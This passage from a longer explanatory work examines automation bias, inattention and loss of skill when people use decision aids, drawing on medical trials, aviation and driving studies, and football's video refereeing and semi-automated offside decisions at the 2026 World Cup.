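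The SCREEN alerts followed a fixed rule rather than machine learning. In a smaller trial in Thailand, described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when clinicians had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. Both trials support giving clinicians alerts, but they don't show how often clinicians were right to dismiss them. A hospital could investigate this by applying Alur and colleagues' test to patients with identical inputs and checking whether sepsis was less common among those whose alerts clinicians dismissed.

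More recently, Dutta, McMurry and Tasi (2026) found that a sepsis model gave some advance warning, but that its high false-positive rate could limit its usefulness unless hospitals chose the alert threshold carefully. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared TREWS in May 2026. The accompanying claim that TREWS had reduced deaths by nearly 20% comes from Johns Hopkins.

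The newest randomised trial, published in June 2026, tested AI feedback on sepsis care rather than a warning system. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) used large language models to measure in near real time whether care met a standard set of treatment requirements. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, but that the feedback had no significant effect on intensive-care admissions or deaths within 30 days. The doctors in the trial treated only 301 patients, so the trial could have missed even a fairly large effect on deaths.

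## Over-reliance, inattention and loss of skill

A clinician who has time to act and has information the software lacks may still accept a wrong recommendation because the software is usually right. People who work with a reliable system for months tend to check it less, and they may also get worse at doing the job without it.

### Three ways to rely on a system too much

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search a patient's bowel for polyps, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. Detection software can analyse the video as she works and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp. If the software marks a harmless fold and she removes tissue from it, she has followed wrong advice. If she has got used to waiting for boxes and misses a polyp that the software also missed, she has stopped watching. If the software breaks down and she can't find polyps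 she would have found five years ago, she has lost skill.

A hospital would have to look for these failures in different situations. Wrong advice causes harm when the software marks something it shouldn't, inattention when the software marks nothing, and loss of skill when the software is switched off.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output, or to miss what the system misses, because of too little checking. It can lead a doctor to remove tissue needlessly or to miss a polyp. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls these two kinds of error commission and omission. Loss of skill is a separate problem, because someone who has lost the skill may check everything carefully and still get it wrong.

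Over-reliance, inattention and loss of skill all reduce d, the term in the net-gain formula for the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects. People can also rely on a system too little. A reviewer who distrusts good advice increases f, the share of correct outputs that she wrongly reverses.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation makes these problems likely. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. By then something has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. But the automation has taken away the routine work that kept the operator in practice.

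An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, but one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct herself. She then can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from her own actions. Her knowledge of the plant also fades, because people find it harder to recall things they seldom use.

An operator who takes over in an emergency may not know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a process by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator has no chance to do this in an emergency.

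Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer decides faster than the operator can, using more information, she can't check its reasoning as it works and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

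Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. She also reported a worry that the first generation of operators was relying on skills from years of manual work, which later generations would not have.

Her argument was based on earlier research, and later tests have supported some parts of it better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound, even though they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. This is a concern for live decisions, which usually depend more on working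 out what is happening than on manual skill.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned doctors to receive either sound advice from ChatGPT or advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases. All the doctors had training in using AI and were free to ignore the advice. Diagnostic accuracy averaged about 85% for doctors who received sound advice and 73% for those whose advice included errors.

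This shows that training did not fully protect the doctors from wrong advice, but it doesn't show how much harm the advice did. The comparison group had correct advice on the same cases, so part of the gap between the groups comes from the help that correct advice gave. Measuring the harm requires a comparison with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included this comparison. Wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

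*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to a live setting. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases were deliberately difficult. In a random selection of these, an AI assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses as the doctor talked. In the others, it also produced suggestions, but the doctor couldn't see them.

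When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnoses agreed with it 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% of the time if they couldn't. Some cases mislead both people and software, so counting every shared mistake as automation bias would greatly exaggerate the problem. The difference of 17 percentage points may be due to over-reliance, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

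The doctors still did better with the assistant overall. They included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 62% without it. People can therefore rely too much on advice and still benefit from it overall, provided it is right often enough. However, consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant. The doctors without it could not look anything up, although they could in a real surgery. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

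Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% of readings right. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the least experienced radiologists and about 45% among the most experienced.

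### Drivers and operators who stop watching

People watch an automated system less closely when it performs consistently and they have other things to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, asked volunteers to fly a simple simulator and manage its fuel while automation monitored the engine for faults. The volunteers noticed only about a third of the faults the automation missed when it was consistently reliable, compared with about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. When monitoring the engine was their only task, consistent automation did not make them less watchful.

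Looking away can be sensible. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, argued that an operator is complacent only if she checks less often than she should, given how quickly things can go wrong and what else needs her attention. Missing a fault doesn't prove that she was complacent. For example, a nurse who checks a stable patient every hour may miss a sudden decline while she is helping someone sicker.

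This defence is weaker for a driver using partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but she must watch the road throughout. A hazard can appear within a couple of seconds. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*, lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. By the end, drivers whose cars could keep themselves in lane were more than twice as likely as when they first received the car to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking their hands off the wheel.

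*A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior Around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) compared where Tesla owners looked just before and just after they switched off Autopilot. The owners looked at the road less while Autopilot was on. The automation may not explain the whole difference, because drivers may switch it off when traffic is getting more difficult, which would also make them look ahead more. The month-long study partly avoids this problem because it followed the same drivers as they got used to the car, but it had very few of them.

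A partly automated car may fail to detect a hazard and so not alert the driver to take over. The driver then has to notice the hazard unprompted. The safety driver of an Uber test car failed to do so in time before a fatal collision in 2018. Some cars try to keep drivers attentive by checking for a hand on the wheel, but a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes the same weakness in making operators keep a log, since they can write down readings without taking them in.

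### Emergency dispatchers who ignored good advice

When someone calls an ambulance for a person in cardiac arrest, the dispatcher has to recognise the arrest from the caller's description. She can then explain how to do chest compressions until the ambulance arrives. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether software could help dispatchers in Copenhagen recognise these arrests.

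The software analysed calls as they happened and updated its estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the estimate passed a threshold, a computer randomly assigned the alert to be shown to the dispatcher or hidden. The trial ran for 16 months and randomised 5,242 calls. The researchers used a national registry to find out which patients had been in cardiac arrest. They analysed 654 confirmed arrests after other exclusions, such as calls where somebody had already started resuscitation.

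Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they saw an alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't. The difference could easily have been due to chance. They took an average of about 1.7 minutes from the start of the call with or without the alert.

Yet across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. When dispatchers saw an alert for a confirmed arrest, it appeared about 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest themselves. They failed to recognise 22 arrests despite the alert.

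Dispatchers had good reason to be sceptical, because more than 80% of the alerts they saw were false. When they suspected a cardiac arrest themselves, they were right 56% of the time, compared with 18% for the software. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the alerts also gave no reasons. A dispatcher who asked the caller one more question instead of acting on the alert was being reasonable, although she then gained almost nothing from the software's earlier detection. The number of alerts probably wasn't the problem, because the trial showed only about five a day across the whole dispatch centre.

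Even so, ignoring the alerts may have been a mistake, because missing a cardiac arrest is much worse than sending an unnecessary ambulance. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert over the whole period, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent the full emergency response to 1,519 more calls that turned out not to be arrests. That is about 28 unnecessary responses for each extra arrest recognised. Obeying every alert would have increased the total number of ambulances sent by 2.7%. A city with spare ambulances might well accept that trade-off.

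The trial could also have missed a real benefit. Its designers planned for enough calls to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points. But dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the analysis, so even following every alert could have added at most 9.5 points. The results are compatible with anything from slightly worse recognition to an improvement of nearly seven points. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, and may have learned things from the alerts that helped them on other calls. Blomberg and colleagues say that they should have given dispatchers more training.

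Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good diagnostic system. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 50 doctors, in which those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. But unlike the Copenhagen dispatchers, who had the advice on their screens, these doctors had to write their own questions to the model, so some may never have received the good advice.

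### Whether endoscopists lose skill

Doctors judge the quality of colonoscopy partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate at four Polish centres in roughly the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced detection software. After its introduction, the software was on for some days and off for others.

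| Period | Software | Procedures | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The share of patients in whom the endoscopists found adenomas without the software fell by 6 percentage points after it was introduced (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This is a large fall for 19 doctors who averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

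But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many diagnostic procedures in the second period, and the new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, as we would expect if their early results were partly luck.

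The results with the software switched on are another reason for caution. If the software had helped as much as it does in most trials, and the patients had been similar, the rate should have been well above 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. Perhaps the endoscopists had become less alert on those days too, or the software did little for them. But a change in the patients would explain the low rates both with and without the software.

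Randomised trials show much more favourable results for AI during the procedure. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a review, cites a meta-analysis with more than 30,000 participants in which software raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7% and cut the share of adenomas that endoscopists missed from 35.3% to 16.1%. Another meta-analysis, *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, covers 48 trials and reports a relative increase of 26% for the system used in Poland.

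The benefit may be smaller where endoscopists are already very good. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,356 participants at centres with high detection rates. Detection increased significantly only in one exploratory subgroup, and the increase was mostly in tiny adenomas. Finding more of these may not prevent many cancers. Current guidelines neither recommend nor advise against routine use of detection software.

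The trials and the Polish study can both be right, because they make different comparisons. A trial compares procedures with and without the software over the same period. If endoscopists have come to depend on the software, they will do badly without it, which makes the software look better than it is. In the Polish centres, comparing procedures after the software was introduced would have favoured it by 25.3% to 22.4%, even though both rates were below the earlier 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this effect may have inflated the benefit in some trials. Their own data can't establish this, since the effect depends on the decline being real.

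In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they used detection software, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
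| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards than before, which is reassuring but not conclusive. The order of the phases was fixed, so the inexperienced doctors may have improved simply because months had passed. The experienced doctors' result is still compatible with a fall of about five points. They also gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they may have given it too little attention to become dependent on it.

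The Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days when their unaided detection fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore think the effect may be temporary. That seems plausible, and the best-known evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills may actually be evidence of inattention. A doctor with decades of experience is unlikely to forget what a polyp looks like in three months, but she could easily get into the habit of waiting for the software to draw a box around it. An eye-tracking study that both teams cite found that endoscopists' eyes travelled less distance when they used detection software.

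van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published letter about the Polish study, add that doctors may redirect their effort to other parts of the job when software reliably does one part. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their own study as hypothesis-generating.

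Trainees who have always had the software are closer to the later generations that worried Bainbridge. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had learned with the software did better in their own later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, who may have differed in other ways.

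### Remedies and the time they take

One way to prevent automation bias is to have people record their own judgement before they see the system's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice about meals. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, although participants disliked them. However, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) found that veterinary radiologists who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Recording a judgement first may therefore reduce over-reliance but also lead people to reject some correct advice.

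Recording a judgment before seeing the system's output also takes up some of the time available for the decision. A clinician can write down whether she suspects sepsis before opening the software's score, but a pilot close to V1 has no time to record an opinion before looking at a warning. In Copenhagen, hiding each alert until the dispatcher had made up her mind would have lost the 20 seconds the alert might have saved.

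Explanations take time to read and don't reliably help. The review that describes the 223 healthcare professionals reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, and that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check. An explanation is probably most useful in a live setting if it makes checking quicker. A box around a suspected polyp shows the endoscopist where to look, so she can check it almost at once. Three sentences about why a patient may have sepsis are little use if the clinician has to search through the records to confirm them.

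Showing how confident the system is takes less time, since a colour or a moving bar may be enough. Confidence displays made no significant difference on average in the earlier meta-analysis of human–AI combinations, but they have helped in at least one fast task. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied pilots who used a computer aid to deal with ice on a simulated aircraft. Pilots who saw a continuously updated display of the aid's confidence stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were quicker to reverse a response that wasn't working. But such displays don't help when the system is confident but wrong, and people need to learn beforehand what the colours mean.

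Another option is to plant test errors so that people keep looking. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airports already insert fake weapons into some X-ray images of luggage and tell the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. However, later work by Wolfe and colleagues suggests that more frequent targets mainly make people more willing to report one, so planted errors may also increase false alarms.

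Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A planted error is also dangerous if nobody can withdraw it in time. For example, a fake cardiac-arrest alert could send an ambulance away from someone who needed it. Test errors are safer in training, where they also take no time from live decisions. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people who had seen an aid fail during training checked it more carefully afterwards, though some still followed a wrong diagnosis.

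Practising without the system does not deprive anyone of its benefits if people do it in a simulator. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found in *Flying the Needles* that how well airline pilots flew manually depended much more on recent practice than on how long ago they had trained. Hospitals could also schedule days without AI, as van de Sande and colleagues propose, but patients on those days would lose any benefit from it. If software raises detection by eight percentage points, turning it off one day in ten means that endoscopists find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 1,000. Practising on recorded videos would avoid this loss.

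Unaided work may not be enough to preserve skill, either. The Polish endoscopists did almost half of their procedures without the software after its introduction, yet their unaided detection fell, if the decline was real. They may have needed feedback on what they had missed, which an ordinary colonoscopy doesn't provide. A hospital could find out whether its practice days work by measuring detection separately with and without AI, as van de Sande and colleagues also recommend.

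Limiting the workload costs money but doesn't reduce the time available for each decision. The 1993 flight-simulator experiment supports limiting it, because people stopped noticing the automation's failures only when they had other tasks as well. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every one, and found this frustrating and ineffective. The workshops did not measure whether a lighter load would have helped them catch more errors. Someone who only watches may also need regular breaks or a change of task, because attention fades quickly.

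Bainbridge did not think that any amount of training or better displays would make a person a good enough backup for failures that give no warning and leave only a few seconds to respond. She argued that a process that can fail this way needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process.

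## Separating measurement from judgement in refereeing

People are poor at watching for rare errors, and football (soccer) tries to spare its referees some of that work. Cameras and a sensor in the ball record what happened, another official watches the replays, and the referee applies the rules. The 2026 men's World Cup relied heavily on this division of labour, and several matches ended in bitter arguments about it.

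### The questions inside one decision

A striker scores just after his team-mate has bumped into a defender. Before the goal counts, officials may have to establish where the players and the ball were, and whether anyone made contact. They may also have to decide whether the contact was a foul, whether the referee's first call was clearly wrong, and how far back to look for other offences.

Positions matter because of the offside law. An attacker is in an offside position if, when a team-mate plays or touches the ball, he is in the opponents' half and nearer their goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent. He commits an offence only if he then becomes involved in play.

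| Question | What cameras or sensors can establish | What someone has to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Where were the players and the ball? | Positions, with some margin of error | Whether a player in an offside position interfered with play |
| Did contact occur? | Whether something touched the ball, and when | Whether a defender played the ball deliberately |
| Was it a foul? | Where the contact was | Whether the challenge was careless, reckless or fair |
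| Was the first call clearly wrong? | Whether it conflicts with a measurement | How sure to be before changing it |
| How far back should officials look? | The time and distance between two events | Whether the earlier event still affected the later one |

A management researcher writing in Stuff distinguishes measurement problems, such as whether the ball crossed the line, from judgement problems, such as whether a tackle was reckless. The researcher argues that measurement problems are the best candidates for automation and that people should keep the questions about fairness and values. This distinction is a sensible starting point, but a single decision about a goal can involve every row of the table, and an error or disputed choice in any row can change the result.

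### How video refereeing works

The video assistant referee (VAR) is a person who watches the match in a separate room with assistants and replay operators. The International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes the laws of football, sets out what this official may do in its *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol*.

The referee must first make a decision as if there were no VAR. The VAR then checks every goal, penalty and red card, and cases in which the referee may have punished the wrong player. Coaches and players do not need to request these checks. If the VAR finds nothing clearly wrong, he usually says nothing, and play continues. If he finds a probable "clear and obvious error" or a serious incident that the referee missed, he recommends a review.

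Only the referee can start a review or make the final decision, so the VAR cannot change a decision. For facts, such as where a foul happened, the referee usually accepts the VAR's description. For subjective matters, such as the force of a tackle, the referee should watch the replay on a monitor beside the pitch.

IFAB sets no time limit on video reviews because it considers accuracy more important than speed. Referees generally cannot review a decision once play has restarted after a stoppage, although they can still deal with violent conduct and a few other serious offences.

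Requiring referees to make a first decision guards against some problems of over-reliance. IFAB argues that letting referees wait for the VAR would make them indecisive, cause too many reviews and leave them in serious trouble if the technology failed.

The "clear and obvious" standard limits the harm from review. In the net-gain formula, it lowers f, the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils, but it also lowers d, the share of errors that the reviewer corrects. A VAR who intervened whenever he would have ruled differently would correct more mistakes but also overturn more reasonable calls. The standard also varies with the referee. According to CNA's *VAR was supposed to take the messy human element out of refereeing*, FIFA's head of refereeing, Pierluigi Collina, expects the VAR to adjust to how much contact the referee is allowing in that match.

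The list of reviewable incidents is another choice. In February 2026 a referee in Italy sent off a Juventus player with a second yellow card after an opponent exaggerated slight contact. The VAR could not intervene because the protocol excluded second yellow cards. IFAB's *Changes to the Laws of the Game 2026/27* adds clearly incorrect second yellow cards to the list and lets competitions review corner kicks if officials can correct a mistake without delaying the restart.

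IFAB is also testing a system in which coaches may challenge decisions twice a match, much as baseball players challenge pitches. *'Small crisis'*, an article on the football site Goal, reports trials in Italy, Malta and Spain. Mark Bullingham, the chief executive of England's Football Association, thinks this reduces the number of interventions and puts the onus on the coach.

### Semi-automated offside

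To judge offside from ordinary video, someone has to pick the moment a player touched the ball and then draw lines across the pitch. Both steps are error-prone. Pooya Soltani, a researcher at Staffordshire University, showed people the kinds of replay officials use. The viewers placed the kick 132 milliseconds too late on average, according to Scientific American's *AI Is Helping Referee Games in Major Sports Leagues, but Limitations Remain*. An attacker running at 8 metres a second covers more than a metre in that time.

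Semi-automated offside technology uses cameras and software to track points on each player's body. At the World Cup, a motion sensor inside the ball took 500 readings a second, which the system combined with the tracking data to find where each player was when someone touched the ball. The Premier League's *Attacking Possession Phase (APP) / Semi-Automated Offside Technology (SAOT)* lists the expected benefits as faster decisions, consistent placement of the offside line and an image for broadcasters and the crowd.

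The system is semi-automated because people still confirm its findings and decide whether the player was involved in play. Sports Illustrated's *FIFA Facing Further Scrutiny After Familiar Controversy* explains that at the World Cup it sent an audio alert to the assistant referee only if a player was more than 10 centimetres offside. The VAR had to check closer calls by hand.

The sensor takes a reading every 2 milliseconds, and our attacker moves only 1.6 centimetres in that time, so there is much less room for error than when a person chooses a video frame. But the cameras also add errors when they estimate where a shoulder or a toe is, so we can't judge the accuracy of the final line from the sensor's speed alone.

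### Does video review make decisions more accurate?

The best-known figures come from *Video assistant referees (VAR)* (Spitz, Wagemans and colleagues, 2021), a study of 2,195 competitive matches in 13 countries. Referees were right 92.1% of the time before the VAR intervened and 98.3% of the time afterwards, according to Western News. The error rate therefore fell by more than three-quarters, from 7.9% to 1.7%.

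Western News does not report who decided which calls were correct, or by what standard. This matters because a judge can check an offside call against a measurement, but can only compare a penalty decision with someone else's interpretation. If refereeing experts judged the calls from the same replays that the VAR saw, some of their agreement with the VAR would come from watching the same pictures.

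A lenient standard would also hide the hardest cases. If judges accept any defensible decision as correct, a penalty call that splits experts evenly never counts as an error, whichever way it goes. The improvement is too large to dismiss, but it probably comes mainly from correcting clear mistakes, so it is weaker evidence about the decisions that people argue over for weeks.

### What slow motion does to judgement

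Referees who see a foul in slow motion tend to punish it more harshly. Spitz, Moors and colleagues at KU Leuven (2018) tested this in *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*. They showed 88 elite referees from five countries clips of possible fouls, either at normal speed or slowed down, and compared the referees' decisions with those of an expert panel.

The referees recognised fouls about equally well at both speeds, agreeing with the panel 61% of the time at normal speed and 63% in slow motion. But they gave more severe cards in slow motion. If the same tackle gets a yellow card at one speed and a red at the other, at least one of those decisions must be wrong, though not necessarily the more severe one.

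One likely reason is that slow motion makes an act look more deliberate. *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) found that people who watched a filmed killing in slow motion were more likely to think the gunman had intended to kill. They felt he had had more time to think, even though they knew the video was slowed down.

Under the VAR protocol, officials should generally use slow motion for facts, such as the point of contact, and normal speed to judge the intensity of a foul. Big Technology's *Automation Makes The World Cup Worse* argues that slow motion worked against the United States striker Folarin Balogun at the World Cup. The referee showed him a red card only after a review that included slow-motion footage. This is weak evidence by itself, since the referee might have reached the same decision at normal speed.

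A column in Mint describes the referee at the monitor as a human in the loop who rarely overrules what he sees there. This may be automation bias, but the column gives no figures. Even a fully independent referee would usually agree with the VAR, because the VAR should call him over only when the mistake looks clear. A refereeing body could test for automation bias in training by sending referees to the monitor with some deliberately wrong recommendations.

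The column recommends recording a person's judgement before showing the machine's output, as some forensic laboratories do. Football already requires the referee to make a first decision, but his second look is not blind, because he walks to the monitor knowing that a colleague thinks he has made a serious mistake.

### Qatar against Switzerland: no picture to check

On 13 June, Switzerland won an early penalty when Qatar's goalkeeper collided with Remo Freuler. Television replays seemed to show Freuler offside just beforehand, but the VAR let the penalty stand and Switzerland scored. Viewers did not see the usual animation of the players' positions.

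About three hours after the 1–1 draw, FIFA said a "brief technical outage" had stopped the system from producing the animation (Harpur and Corrigan, 2026, *Fifa admits offside system glitch during Switzerland goal decision against Qatar*). It said the VAR had still checked the positions in the normal way and found nobody offside.

FIFA also published still images with lines drawn on them, but Sports Illustrated thought Freuler still looked offside in them. The Mint column accepts the decision but describes the lines as drawn manually to justify it. FIFA says the VAR used them. Outsiders can't tell which account is right from pictures released hours later. Gary Neville, a former England defender commentating on British television, compared FIFA's withholding of the evidence to a dictatorship.

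According to FIFA, the failure did not affect the decision, but without evidence the public could not tell a correct call from a covered-up mistake. FIFA could easily have avoided most of the trouble. If the VAR had lines on his screen during the match, broadcasters could have shown them within minutes.

### Croatia against Portugal: a touch nobody could see

In the round of 32 on 2 July, Portugal led Croatia 2–1 in stoppage time when Ivan Perišić crossed the ball towards his team-mate Igor Matanović. It then came off the Portuguese defender Renato Veiga and reached Mario Pašalić, who passed it across the goal for Joško Gvardiol to score. Croatia celebrated an equaliser in the 103rd minute.

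Pašalić had been onside when Perišić crossed the ball. But the sensor registered a faint touch as the ball passed Matanović, and by then Pašalić was offside. The VAR, Jarred Gillett, recommended a review. The referee, Espen Eskås, then disallowed the goal, and Croatia were out of the tournament.

Portugal's manager, Roberto Martínez, said that the chip in the ball made this "not a subjective opinion". Church (2026), in *How the new World Cup ball helped knock Croatia out*, agrees, but notes that officials had to treat Veiga's touch as accidental. If he had played the ball deliberately, Pašalić would have been onside again. No sensor could judge whether the touch was deliberate, though officials could do so easily because the ball hit Veiga's back.

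*FIFA defend VAR decision to disallow Croatia's stoppage time equaliser* reports that Eskås went to the monitor, although the touch was not visible on television replays. He would have had little evidence to look at except a graph with a spike in it. He could formally reject the reading but had almost no independent way to check it. The protocol allows a referee to use the monitor for a factual decision if this helps to "sell" it to players, which may be the most his visit could achieve.

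The spike is strong evidence of a touch only if the sensor rarely produces one when nothing has touched the ball. Several reports suggested that the ball had only brushed Matanović's hair. Sky Sport's *Collina* (2026) summarises an interview in which Collina replied that the system does not detect contact with hair, so the spike must have come from Matanović's head. But FIFA said that the sensors can determine "any slight contact", in a statement reproduced in NDTV's *FIFA Clarifies Why Croatia's 2nd Goal Against Portugal Was Disallowed By VAR* (2026). If Collina is right, FIFA's claim is too strong. If hair can cause a spike, this one does not prove that the ball touched Matanović's head, and someone has to decide whether brushing a player's hair counts as touching him. FIFA could help by publishing tests of how the sensor responds to hair, heads and near misses.

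Collina used the same kind of graph to defend an England goal against Norway in the quarter-finals, scored after the ball had appeared to hit an overhead camera cable. He said the line stayed flat except for a slight wave caused by air. Air and spin can evidently disturb the reading, so a person has to choose how large a disturbance counts as a touch, though that choice may be a very good one.

Many critics accepted the reading but still disliked the result. Croatia's manager, Zlatko Dalić, said that the technology "kills the emotions". Roger Pielke Jr., a sports-governance writer quoted in Big Technology, called the decision technically correct but doubted that it was good for the game. Collina answers that players celebrate when they score and again when officials confirm the goal, and that emotion should rest on a correct decision. He notes that people still argue about whether England's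 shot crossed the line in the 1966 final.

Both sides have a reasonable case, because they disagree about what the offside rule is for. The rule exists to stop attackers waiting near the goal, and a graze that nobody can see gives the attacking team no obvious advantage. Officials in earlier tournaments would probably have allowed the goal. FIFA enforced the same wording more precisely, which made the rule stricter in practice. IFAB could change the law to count only touches that visibly alter the ball's path, but then officials would have to judge what is visible.

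### Argentina against Egypt: a foul at the other end

In the round of 16, Egypt led Argentina 1–0 when Mostafa Ziko scored in the 58th minute. The VAR found that Egypt's Marwan Attia had stepped on Lisandro Martínez's foot earlier in the move, more than 80 metres from where Ziko scored. The referee watched the replay and disallowed the goal. Ziko scored again soon afterwards, but Argentina came back to win 3–2.

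When checking a goal for an earlier foul, a video assistant referee (VAR) may look back only as far as the start of the attacking possession phase. Collina said there is no fixed limit on distance or time, according to Bolavip's *FIFA’s referee chief Pierluigi Collina defends officials’ integrity* (2026). The foul must have affected the goal. The Premier League calls the attacking possession phase subjective, and tells officials to consider the momentum of the attack and whether the defence had a chance to reset.

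Two former referees disagreed about this goal. Chris Foy saw one continuous move, because the ball kept travelling forward. Mark Clattenburg thought the time and distance had broken the connection. They could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the move was continuous.

A fixed limit would replace that judgement with a measurement. Refsplaining's *What training do video assistant referees receive?* describes discussions of two such limits. Looking back only as far as the halfway line would let a team score on a fast break after winning the ball with a foul in its own half. A limit of about 20 seconds would cause problems when a team keeps the ball near the opponents' goal for longer.

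Ziko's goal would have stood under a halfway-line rule. Whether it would have stood under a 20-second rule depends on the timing, which Western News gives as both 17 seconds and nearly a minute. Officials would also need to agree on when to start the clock. Fixed limits would make decisions more predictable, but somebody would have to choose them, and they would sometimes allow goals that plainly resulted from a foul.

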